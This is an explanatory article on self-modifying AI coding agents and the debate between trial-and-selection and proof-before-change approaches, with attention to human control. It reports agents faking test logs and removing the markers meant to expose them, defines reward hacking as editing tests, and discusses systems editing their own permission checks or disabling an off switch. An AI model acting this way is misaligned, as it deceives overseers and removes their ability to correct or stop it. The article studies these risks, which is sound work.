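# Controllability of self-modifying AI systems and undetected faults in the code they write for themselves

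## How an AI system changes its own programs, and what control over it means

An AI system modifies itself when it changes its own prompts, tools, program code, training code or weights in a way that alters how it later behaves. Most self-modifying systems make a change, test the result and keep it if it scores well. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that design more capable machines, through the learning programs that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1987, to today's agents. Researchers now disagree about whether changes that arise partly by chance produce lasting improvement, and about what happens to human control when the code a system writes for itself contains errors that nobody notices.

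Current AI agents consist of a foundation model and a harness. The foundation model is a large trained neural network that does the reasoning and writes the code. The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is the ordinary program around it, including its prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes how the harness determines what the model reads at each step, which tools it may use, how much of a long conversation it retains and when the work is over. The harness makes a large difference to what the same model can do. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of the foundation model GLM-5 fixed and let it revise only its harness. Its success rate on AppWorld, a set of test tasks that run across several applications, rose from 44.4% to 85.0%.

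### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent that fixes software bugs has only one editing tool, which overwrites a whole file. To change one line in a 2,000-line file, the agent's foundation model has to write out all 2,000 lines again.

The turn begins with a run in which the agent works through 60 bug reports, each with tests that show whether the repair succeeded, and solves 24. Its harness saves a log of every attempt. A foundation model, either the agent's own or another, then reads the logs of the failures and looks for a cause common to several. Here it finds that the agent often lost or garbled lines it had no reason to touch. This diagnosis can be wrong. *HarnessCompass* (2026) warns of misattribution, in which the model attributes a failure to a missing tool when the agent reasoned badly, or to the agent when the harness was defective.

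The diagnosis leads to a proposal to add a tool that replaces one passage of text without changing the rest of the file. The agent opens its own source code, as it would any other code, and writes the tool. This produces a variant, which is a version of the system created by self-modification. The variant works through the same 60 reports and solves 31.

A selection rule then determines which variants the system keeps and changes further. *Self-Harness* uses a strict rule. Zhang and colleagues divide the tasks into two groups and show the model logs from only the first. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of solved tasks in each group, the system accepts an edit only when Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above zero. It therefore rejects an edit that gains ten tasks in one group but loses one in the other. They call the second group "held-out", but it affects every selection,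 and strictly held-out tasks would play no part in proposing or selecting changes.

Other systems use a more lenient rule for keeping variants. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every variant that can still edit code, including weak ones, in case a weak variant has strong descendants. Under either rule, a variant's lineage is the chain of ancestors leading to it from the first version of the system.

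In most systems with a loop of this kind, the part that proposes changes runs on a fixed harness that people designed. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes how some researchers moved away from that arrangement, replacing separate "meta-agents" that invent new agents with agents that edit their own code and pass the edits on to their descendants. This affects control. In the example, the agent will use the new editing tool both to repair other people's software and to make its next change to itself, so if the tool contains an error, the error will affect that change too.

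### What the system can change

Ren and colleagues write an agent at a given moment as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the foundation model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ stands for the harness, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A self-modification is a lasting change to one or both. Notes that an agent makes during a task and then discards do not count, however much they affect that task.

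Prompts are the easiest thing to change. In *Self-Harness*, the model MiniMax M2.5 rewrote its opening instruction so that it would create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Changes to harness code add or alter mechanisms, such as the invented editing tool. In another such change, MiniMax M2.5 switched on a limit for itself that interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating a failed approach.

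Training code is the program that produces a model's weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on every new version of its model Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up was about threefold for a model from May 2025 and about 52-fold for one from April 2026. Such rewriting becomes self-modification when the code is then used to train the system's own next version.

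A system can also change its weights by training on its own attempts and on the rewards or criticism they receive. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an agent that changes its harness and its weights together. Ren and colleagues find that updates to the weights are slower and more costly and affect behaviour broadly, while changes to the harness are quicker and easier to reverse. Changes to the harness are also easier to check, because a person can read a new editing tool line by line but cannot read a new set of weights that way.

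### Where chance enters

The crudest source of randomness is blind mutation, in which a program alters instructions at random, without regard to what they do, and a test picks out the rare useful result. A foundation model instead writes text piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution that depends on everything it has read so far. The same logs can therefore lead to different proposals on different runs, and the same proposal can lead to different code. But after reading logs that show many garbled files, the model will propose a better editing tool much more often than a change unrelated to files.

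Some systems also choose at random which ancestor to change next. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues give each variant a weight w = s × h and draw parents in proportion to it. The factor s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) rises with the share α of tasks that the variant solves, and h = 1/(1 + n) falls with its number n of working children. Among variants with no working children, one that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 and one that solves a fifth gets about 0.05, so the program picks the first about ten times as often. Once the stronger variant has four working children, its weight drops to 0.1, and the program picks it only about twice as often as the weaker one.

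The test score also varies by chance, since an agent that solves a task today may fail it tomorrow. In the invented example, the variant solved 31 tasks and its parent solved 24. If an agent had a 40% chance of solving each task and was run twice without any changes, the second run would solve at least seven more tasks than the first about one time in nine. Real agents solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never, so their scores vary less than this, but they still vary.

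Noise is a difference in score that comes from chance rather than the change. Lawful improvement is a gain that results from the change, repeats in a second measurement and carries over to new tasks. The seven extra repairs would be lawful if they appeared again in another run, disappeared when somebody removed the new tool, and were matched by a similar gain on bug reports outside the original 60. How the change arose doesn't matter, so a change proposed by chance can still be a lawful improvement. An agent that learns to edit the tests will also score well every time, but that gain is not lawful. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score should measure.

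In *Self-Harness*, Zhang and colleagues repeat their tests so that a single lucky run does not get an edit accepted. This works well against harmful edits but does much less to stop edits that have no effect. Such an edit is as likely to score slightly higher as slightly lower in each group of tasks, so where exact ties are rare, it passes their acceptance rule about one time in four, however many repeats they run.

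### Faults, failures and tests

A fault is an error in the code. A failure is the wrong result that the fault produces when it takes effect, and a visible failure is one that a test or a person notices. A program can contain a fault for years without failing because the circumstances that trigger it never arise. An undetected fault is one that gets past every test and review of the code and stays in use.

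Suppose the new editing tool replaces every occurrence of a passage when it should replace only one, but always records "one replacement" in the log. In nearly all of the 60 repairs, the passage occurs only once, so the tool works correctly.

A test runs a program on particular inputs and compares the outcome with what the tester expected. A pass shows only that the outcome was right for those inputs, in the respects the tester thought to compare. If a fault takes effect in one repair out of a hundred, there is about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that it will not appear in 60 repairs. Even when it does appear, the tests may check only the reported bug and miss damage further down the file.

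Selecting edits by their total score makes this worse. If an edit lets the system pass seven new tasks but fail one it used to pass, the total rises by six, and chance alone can easily change the total by more than one. The system therefore keeps the fault along with the benefit. Zhang and colleagues concede that higher-stakes changes would need a stricter check than requiring that the pass rate not fall.

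### What control means

Controllability is people's ability to predict, inspect, correct and stop a system, including after it has changed itself. It matters most for goal-directed systems, which choose actions by how well they serve an objective. The bug-repairing agent is modestly goal-directed, since it picks whatever steps seem likely to make the tests pass. Scribner (2026) reports in *What "RSI" means* that some theorists worry that an advanced system might resist shutdown or modification if staying in operation helped it reach its goals.

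Predicting a system means knowing roughly what it will do before it acts. People mostly base their predictions on its past behavior, but after the system modifies itself, that behavior is from an earlier version.

Inspection means finding out what the system did and why, from its code and its logs. The faulty editing tool undermines inspection because a reviewer who trusts the log will believe that one passage changed when three did. Zhang and colleagues, discussing the safety of the Darwin Gödel Machine, also expect that many rounds of self-modification could produce internal logic too complex for people to follow. Inspection also depends on access. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how well people oversee its agents, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Outsiders still have only partial access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D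 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Correction means repairing a fault or going back to a version without it. An archive of earlier variants makes going back possible if somebody knows which variant introduced the fault, but later changes may depend on the faulty one. *HarnessCompass* reports that edits to prompts, tools and memory interfere with one another when a system makes them together, which suggests that removing one may have unforeseen effects.

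A system is easiest to stop when the mechanism for stopping it is outside the code it can rewrite. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, with a strict time limit on each run. Its designers suggest also building in a part that the system cannot modify and that can halt the rest. Designers have to make this choice deliberately, because the harness often contains permission rules and checks, and a system free to edit its whole harness can edit those too.

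### Where matters stand in late 2026

Research agents now rewrite their own harnesses around a fixed foundation model. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this without running candidate variants on test tasks. In the large AI companies, models write most of the code, while people choose the goals and review the work. As of May 2026, models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. No company has handed the whole cycle over to AI. Scribner reported in September 2026 that, by Anthropic's estimate, AI led about 26% of the company's research and development.

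There are four positions in the debate over such systems. Supporters of trial and selection, including the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, hold that nobody can prove in practice that most changes will help, so a system should try changes, measure the results and build on what works. Supporters of proof before change start from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that adopts a change only after proving that it will raise the machine's expected future reward. A more pessimistic group argues that no method, including tests and proofs, can guarantee human control over every system able to rewrite itself. Their opponents answer that people need to control only the particular systems they build, and can do so with isolation, records, staged tests and a reliable way to stop them.

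## The case for trial and selection

Supporters of trial and selection hold that nobody has to understand a change before making it, provided that it is tested afterwards and kept only if it passes. In the first years of computing, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. An experimenter would see how well one child machine learned, then try another and see whether it did better. Turing likened this to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

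Turing thought it "probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine". He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. An orderly search can begin with a long stretch of possibilities that contains no solution, whereas random picks are spread across the whole range. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, but the orderly method is faster there because only 81 qualifies. Counting up from 51 reaches 81 on the 31st try, while random guessing would take about 149 tries on average. Random search works well when there are many acceptable solutions, as Turing believed there are in learning.

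Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. But Turing still saw value in diagnosing faults, because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause could probably think of a change to cure it, and so would make faster progress than evolution does.

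### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software does the experimenter's job. Zhang and colleagues started it with one deliberately simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Their main experiment used a version of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, in which people had checked that every task was solvable. The foundation model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed frozen.

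Each iteration starts by drawing a parent at random from the archive, weighted by score and number of working children. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the parent from its code, the log of its failed attempt at one bug report, the repair it proposed, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 is instructed to list possible improvements, choose one that would help with any software project, and write it up as a feature request. The parent implements this request in its own code, producing a new variant. Showing o1 the private tests could let answers leak into the new code. Zhang and colleagues checked logs and changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

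The new variant first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a variant that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive goes on to another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since 60 tasks cost about $350 and a whole run costs about $22,000. The program added the 51.3% of variants that could still edit code to the archive and discarded the rest.

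Turing addressed an apparent paradox about how a learning machine's rules can change if they describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only minor, short-lived rules while the fundamental ones stay fixed, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the same division. The agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests or the weights of the foundation model. People designed all of those, and they stayed the same throughout.

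### Results after 80 iterations

After 80 iterations, the best variant solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225 tasks. The system gave itself an editor that replaces a chosen passage, a way to view selected lines, a routine that makes several attempts and has a model pick the best, and a record of what earlier attempts had tried. Nobody had specified these features, though each is easy to understand once it exists.

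Zhang and colleagues ran reduced versions of the design to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores below come from the 50 tasks used to guide selection during the run.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any change | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the best-scoring variant | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
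| Keeps only the latest working variant | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive there was almost no progress, because one poor change held back every later one. When the first agent made every change, without using any of the improvements, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Trial and selection with an archive therefore explain well over half of the 30-point gain, leaving about 11 points for the agent's growing skill at changing itself. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not due to one lucky run. Higher spending may explain part of the lead, since the reduced versions cost less than half as much to run on SWE-bench.

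In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench variant, the new variants at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet their descendants beat every earlier variant. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Sakana AI, which built the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia, credits weak ancestors with features that later led to large gains. The low scores may also be partly noise, if a sound change happened to score badly. Either way, an acceptance rule as strict as the one in *Self-Harness* would have rejected both variants and lost all their descendants.

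The best evidence that these gains were legitimate is that they carried over to other benchmarks, models and programming languages. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, which is twice the first agent's score and almost as high as the score of the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the foundation model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. An agent that evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one that evolved on exercises in all of them.

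The Polyglot agent transferred poorly between models. It had evolved with o3-mini solving the exercises. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved them instead, it beat the first agent by only about three tasks out of 225. Much of its improvement may have come from compensating for o3-mini's tendencies. Selection also favours anything that raises a score. In some experiments, the system faked test logs or removed the markers meant to expose such fakes, and Sakana AI discovered this from the recorded history of changes.

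### Whether a better coder is a better self-modifier

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by their scores on coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues' key assumption is that a higher score means better coding, and that better coding means better self-modification, because changing one's own code is a coding task. Their data give this some support. In the full system, 51.3% of new variants could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change.

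*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption more directly by running several systems to the end and comparing each agent's score with the best score any of its descendants reached. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none, with more weight given to agents whose scores were based on more tests. Squaring 0.285 gives about 0.08, so on SWE-bench an agent's own score accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The correlations were little stronger overall for an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), at 0.444 on SWE-bench and 0.274 on Polyglot.

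Noise in the scores probably explains some of this weak correlation. A few dozen tasks measure an agent's coding skill imprecisely, which lowers the correlation between its score and the quality of its descendants. Coding skill itself may therefore matter more than these figures suggest. But a selection rule can use only the measured scores, and those predicted the quality of descendants poorly.

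The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a different guide. It judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's word for an ancestor together with all its descendants, and adds up their results:

clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A solved 5 of 20 tasks, but its two children solved 12 and 13 of 20. The clade, meaning A and its children, solved 30 of 60, so A scores 50% and ranks above agent B, which has no children and solved 9 of 20. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula, B would be about 15 times as likely as A to become the next parent, because A's own score is low and it already has two children.

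The system chooses which agent produces the next variant by Thompson sampling, a method that dates from the 1930s. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution centred near the agent's clade score, and it picks the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when the clade has attempted few tasks and narrows as results accumulate, so a little-tested agent is sometimes chosen over one with a higher clade score, which tests its potential. As the budget runs out, the system narrows all the distributions further to concentrate on the strongest clades.

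The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making variants from testing them. It tests one agent on one task at a time, so an agent that fails its first few tasks uses little of the budget. It creates a new variant only when the number of agents it already has is at most N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents.

Starting from the same agent and using 800 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50.0%). These scores are too close to settle which method is best. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, respectively. The difference in computing time was much clearer: on SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised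 the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the run, compared with 34.8% for the first agent.

Wang and colleagues use a theorem to connect their method to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, without searching for proofs, if it were given the exact expected quality of each agent's best descendant. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, repeating a test does not change its expected result, proofs use no resources and every self-modification uses the same amount. The actual system can only estimate the quality of the best descendant from past results, so it does not inherit the Gödel machine's guarantee.

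### Editing the improvement procedure

Outside coding, the link between doing a task well and improving oneself is even weaker. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent that learns to write better poems does not become better at rewriting its own code as a result. The paper also notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine never changes the step that decides what to improve, because that step follows fixed, human-written instructions for diagnosis.

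One system puts two agents into a single editable program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent rewrites both the task agent and itself, so the system can change how it looks for improvements. This gave no advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot. The median score on the full benchmark over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain was comparable.

The difference appeared in other kinds of work. In one test the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper, and in another it had to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The new system's median score on held-out tasks rose from 0.0 to 0.710 for papers and from 0.060 to 0.372 for the robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine, with its instructions for coding, had a median of 0.0 on both. After people rewrote those instructions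 for each kind of task, it reached 0.590 and 0.348, and the new system, with its editable procedure, no longer had a statistically significant lead.

The starting score of 0.0 for papers makes the gain look larger than it was. The first agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the improvement came from learning to use that format. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right if acceptances and rejections were equally common.

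Zhang and colleagues then measured skill at improving agents separately from skill at a task. They took agents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred agents scored 0.0 at first. They then had 50 iterations to produce better graders, with the meta agent held fixed, and the best graders reached a median of 0.630. The same procedure ended at 0.0 when it started from the original agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. An agent that fails at a task could therefore be good at producing agents that succeed, and selecting on task scores alone would overlook it. Here too, some of the gain came from getting the format right.

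The meta agents had given themselves a memory for conclusions and a program that tracked scores across generations. The agent planned its next change using a stored note that the previous generation had over-corrected and now accepted 94% of papers. Using past results in this way is a modest form of understanding, and it came from trial and selection.

It is less certain that such gains build on each other. After 200 iterations on mathematics grading, runs that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tests again stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues do not regard their results as evidence that improvement speeds itself up.

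### How much understanding helps

Advocates of trial and selection argue that it is unnecessary to understand a change before testing it. Such understanding can still be useful, and several systems from 2026 benefit from studying changes or failures more closely before they test anything.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) adds a foundation model as a judge, which compares the code of each new variant with up to ten strong earlier ones without access to the tasks or the results. The system then tests the most promising variants first. Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. The system started from the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent and used the same model to solve the exercises. It reached 35.1% on Polyglot after 30 steps, compared with 30.7% after 80 steps in the original work. Three further runs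 ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. Fu and colleagues had to use a newer model to write the changes, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

The Mendel Gödel Machine improves the diagnosis instead. Earlier systems usually show the model one failed attempt at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* adds comparisons between one agent's attempts at two different tasks, and between attempts at the same task by agents from different lineages. Suppose a task relies on ten parts of the harness and the agent fails because one of them is defective. Without more information, a guess at the defective part has a one in ten chance of being right. If the same defect caused a failure on another task, and the two tasks share only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. A successful attempt by another agent can help rule out parts in a similar way.

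The Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from the same agent and used 200 tests each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the starting agent scored 68.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised this to 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 73.3%. On a Polyglot subset, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent also improved on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent fell to 13.3%. The SWE-bench gains carried over to another foundation model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the starting agent solved 45.0% of the 60 tasks, and the agent that had evolved with a small Qwen model solved 75.0%.

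The reduced version without the comparison across tasks scored 79.7% on Polyglot, and the one without the comparison across lineages scored 74.6%. The second score is lower than the 77.9% scored by the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither comparison. The gap is about two tasks, so chance could easily explain it, but chance could also have affected the larger differences. The designers acknowledge that they ran few repetitions and that better evidence does not guarantee a correct change.

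ELITE, a system from Ren and colleagues, is a more serious challenge to selection by score because it improved an agent without testing variants on tasks. In each generation it writes seven changes to the same parent and checks only that each variant runs and keeps to the required interfaces. A foundation model then reads the code, identifies which changes are compatible and combines them into a single descendant. On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average score over three runs rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, which selected variants by their scores on those same tasks, reached 86.7% and 88.3%.

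On other benchmarks the order reversed. ELITE's agent gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version, and 5.3 on Polyglot. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent lost 0.7 and 1.3 points, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's gained 1.3 and 0.7. When Ren and colleagues made ELITE pick the best-scoring of the seven variants instead of combining them, it reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but transferred less well than before. Repeated selection on the same tasks seems to have produced agents that suit those tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine may have transferred well in 2025 because its starting agent was so weak that almost any sensible editing tool would help on every benchmark. With a 2026 model, the same simple starting agent already solved 64% of the Polyglot tasks.

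ELITE still used some trials. When Ren and colleagues removed the checks that each variant runs, the average score on SWE-bench Pro ended at 59.4%, slightly below where it had started. In one run they analysed afterwards, six of the first seven variants solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, and the other solved 3.3%. The model then read all seven and built a descendant that solved 81.7%.

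## The case for proof before change

Test scores can mislead a system that uses them to select variants, because they vary by chance and miss faults that rarely take effect. Supporters of proof before change want the system to prove what a change will do before adopting it. A proof does not depend on chance, and it covers every input that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test.

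Some supporters demand a proof that a change is beneficial. Others would accept a proof that it is safe, meaning that it preserves some property people care about, and would rely on testing to judge whether it is beneficial.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) gives the most exact statement of the requirement that a system prove a change beneficial before making it. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formula can refer to itself. A Gödel machine is a program that starts with two parts. The problem solver acts in the world and can be any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for provable improvements to the whole program, including itself.

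The machine's goal is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the machine's current state, Env is the state of its environment, t is the current time, T is the end of the machine's life, and r is the reward at each step. The resources used for computing count too, including those used to search for proofs.

The searcher starts from axioms, which are formal statements accepted without proof. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what the starting program contains, which inputs count as reward and what the designers know about the environment. That knowledge can be incomplete, in which case the axioms specify a set of possible environments. The axioms also include the standard rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity,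 just as some programs print their own source code.

To find proofs, the searcher runs many small programs that write them. These programs can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines or record an observed fact about the machine's state, so an invalid step can never enter a proof. They also write candidate replacements for the machine's software. The search succeeds when a proof ends in a line of this form:

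u(switch to the replacement at time t₁) > u(keep the present program at time t₁)

The machine then checks that t₁ has not passed, changes one bit from 0 to 1 and hands control to the replacement. It never has to calculate either side of the inequality exactly. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If installing the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, he expects it to be easy to prove the change worthwhile, whatever the exact utilities are.

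The replacement may rewrite all the software, and Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007) points out that it may even destroy the proof searcher. For instance, a machine near the end of its life might prove that it would earn more by stopping the search and spending all its remaining time on its work.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

By Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, whenever the machine adopts a provable improvement, switching has a higher expected utility than waiting for an alternative, even though a much better one may be just a little further into the search. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so the value of keeping it already includes every better replacement the searcher might find later. If waiting were worth more, the inequality would be false, and a searcher with true axioms could not prove it.

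The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not contradict one another. Consistent axioms can still describe the hardware or the environment wrongly, and a valid proof from such axioms can support a harmful change. The guarantee also concerns expected utility, so an optimal change can still turn out badly.

The theorem also does not protect human control, because "optimal" means optimal by the machine's own utility function. If the machine could prove that disabling its off switch would raise its expected reward, it would disable the switch, and the change would still count as optimal under the theorem. Designers who want the machine to remain correctable have to write that into the utility function or put the off switch where the machine cannot disable it.

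The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve, either. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system of this kind that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass over some real improvements. Schmidhuber acknowledges that for some environments and utility functions, the machine would never prove any change worthwhile. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people could do little with an unprovable improvement either. That reply is weak, because people often adopt unproved improvements after testing them, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same. Schmidhuber later co-wrote the paper by Wang and colleagues on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which also relies on tests.

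### Very many changes, each with a chance of disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He bases his argument for proof on the number of changes a system might make. If a system rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite carries a separate one-in-a-million chance of disaster, disaster is almost certain. Yudkowsky wants the total risk to stop growing with the number of changes, but he does not ask for perfect safety.

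Testing cannot show that a change's chance of failure is small enough. To be 95% confident that a change fails on fewer than one task in a billion, a tester must run about three billion tasks without a failure. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $6 a task, that would cost about $18 billion for one change, and the next change would need its own tests. The result would also hold only for tasks like those in the test, whereas a system that keeps growing more capable will meet new circumstances.

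A computer can check a proof of ten billion steps about as reliably as a proof of ten. If the axioms are true, every change that the system proves safe is safe. The remaining risk lies mostly in the axioms, and the system takes that risk once rather than with every change. Yudkowsky cited the chip industry as a precedent, where engineers use machine-checked proofs because nobody can patch a chip with 155 million transistors after manufacture. He also thought self-modification was unusually well suited to proof because it happens inside a computer, where each instruction has a highly predictable effect.

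He limited the argument to changes that could cause catastrophic failure, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. A goal-directed system has a reason to keep its goals, just as a peaceful person has a reason to refuse a drug that would make them violent. But the system could still change its goals by mistake.

Critics dispute the premise that the risks are separate and stay the same size. If the chance of disaster were 1% for the first change and fell tenfold with each one after that, the total would never exceed about 1.1%. They also argue that statistics can give long-run guarantees without proofs about code, for example by requiring a system to balance every risk against information that will reduce later risks. Yudkowsky replied that he would accept such a guarantee from any source if its assumptions were true, but he could not see what would keep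 them true as circumstances changed. His argument is strongest for irreversible disasters. People can tolerate a much higher chance of error at each step when they can notice a bad change and reverse it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle for systems that rely on proof. It arises when such a system considers a successor that relies on proof in the same way, and it comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

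If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true". T can prove this formula only if it can also prove P, even though the formula seems to be a harmless expression of confidence in T.

This follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves □P → P, and add "P is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

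Now take an agent that acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent cannot work out beforehand everything the successor will do, and if it could, it would hardly need the successor. But it can prove something general, namely that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe". To conclude that b really is safe, it needs one more step:

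□(b is safe) → (b is safe)

By Löb's theorem, T proves this step only for actions that T can already prove safe without it. The agent would have to find those proofs itself, one action at a time. It cannot approve the successor simply because both use the same reliable method, although a person would find that reason obvious.

The Gödel machine faces the same difficulty. Much of the benefit of a faster proof searcher comes from the later changes it will find. To count that benefit, the machine must prove that any change it can prove good is in fact good, which amounts to proving that its own axioms can be trusted. Schmidhuber's example of a faster subroutine is therefore easy only when the subroutine's other benefits are enough to justify the change.

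MIRI's researchers call the study of this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions. One partial solution gives the agent a stronger formal system than its successor. If T₁ consists of T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, an agent using T₁ can trust a successor using T. But that successor can trust only a still weaker system, so an agent that starts 100 levels up can approve only 100 successive replacements. Yudkowsky compared this to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

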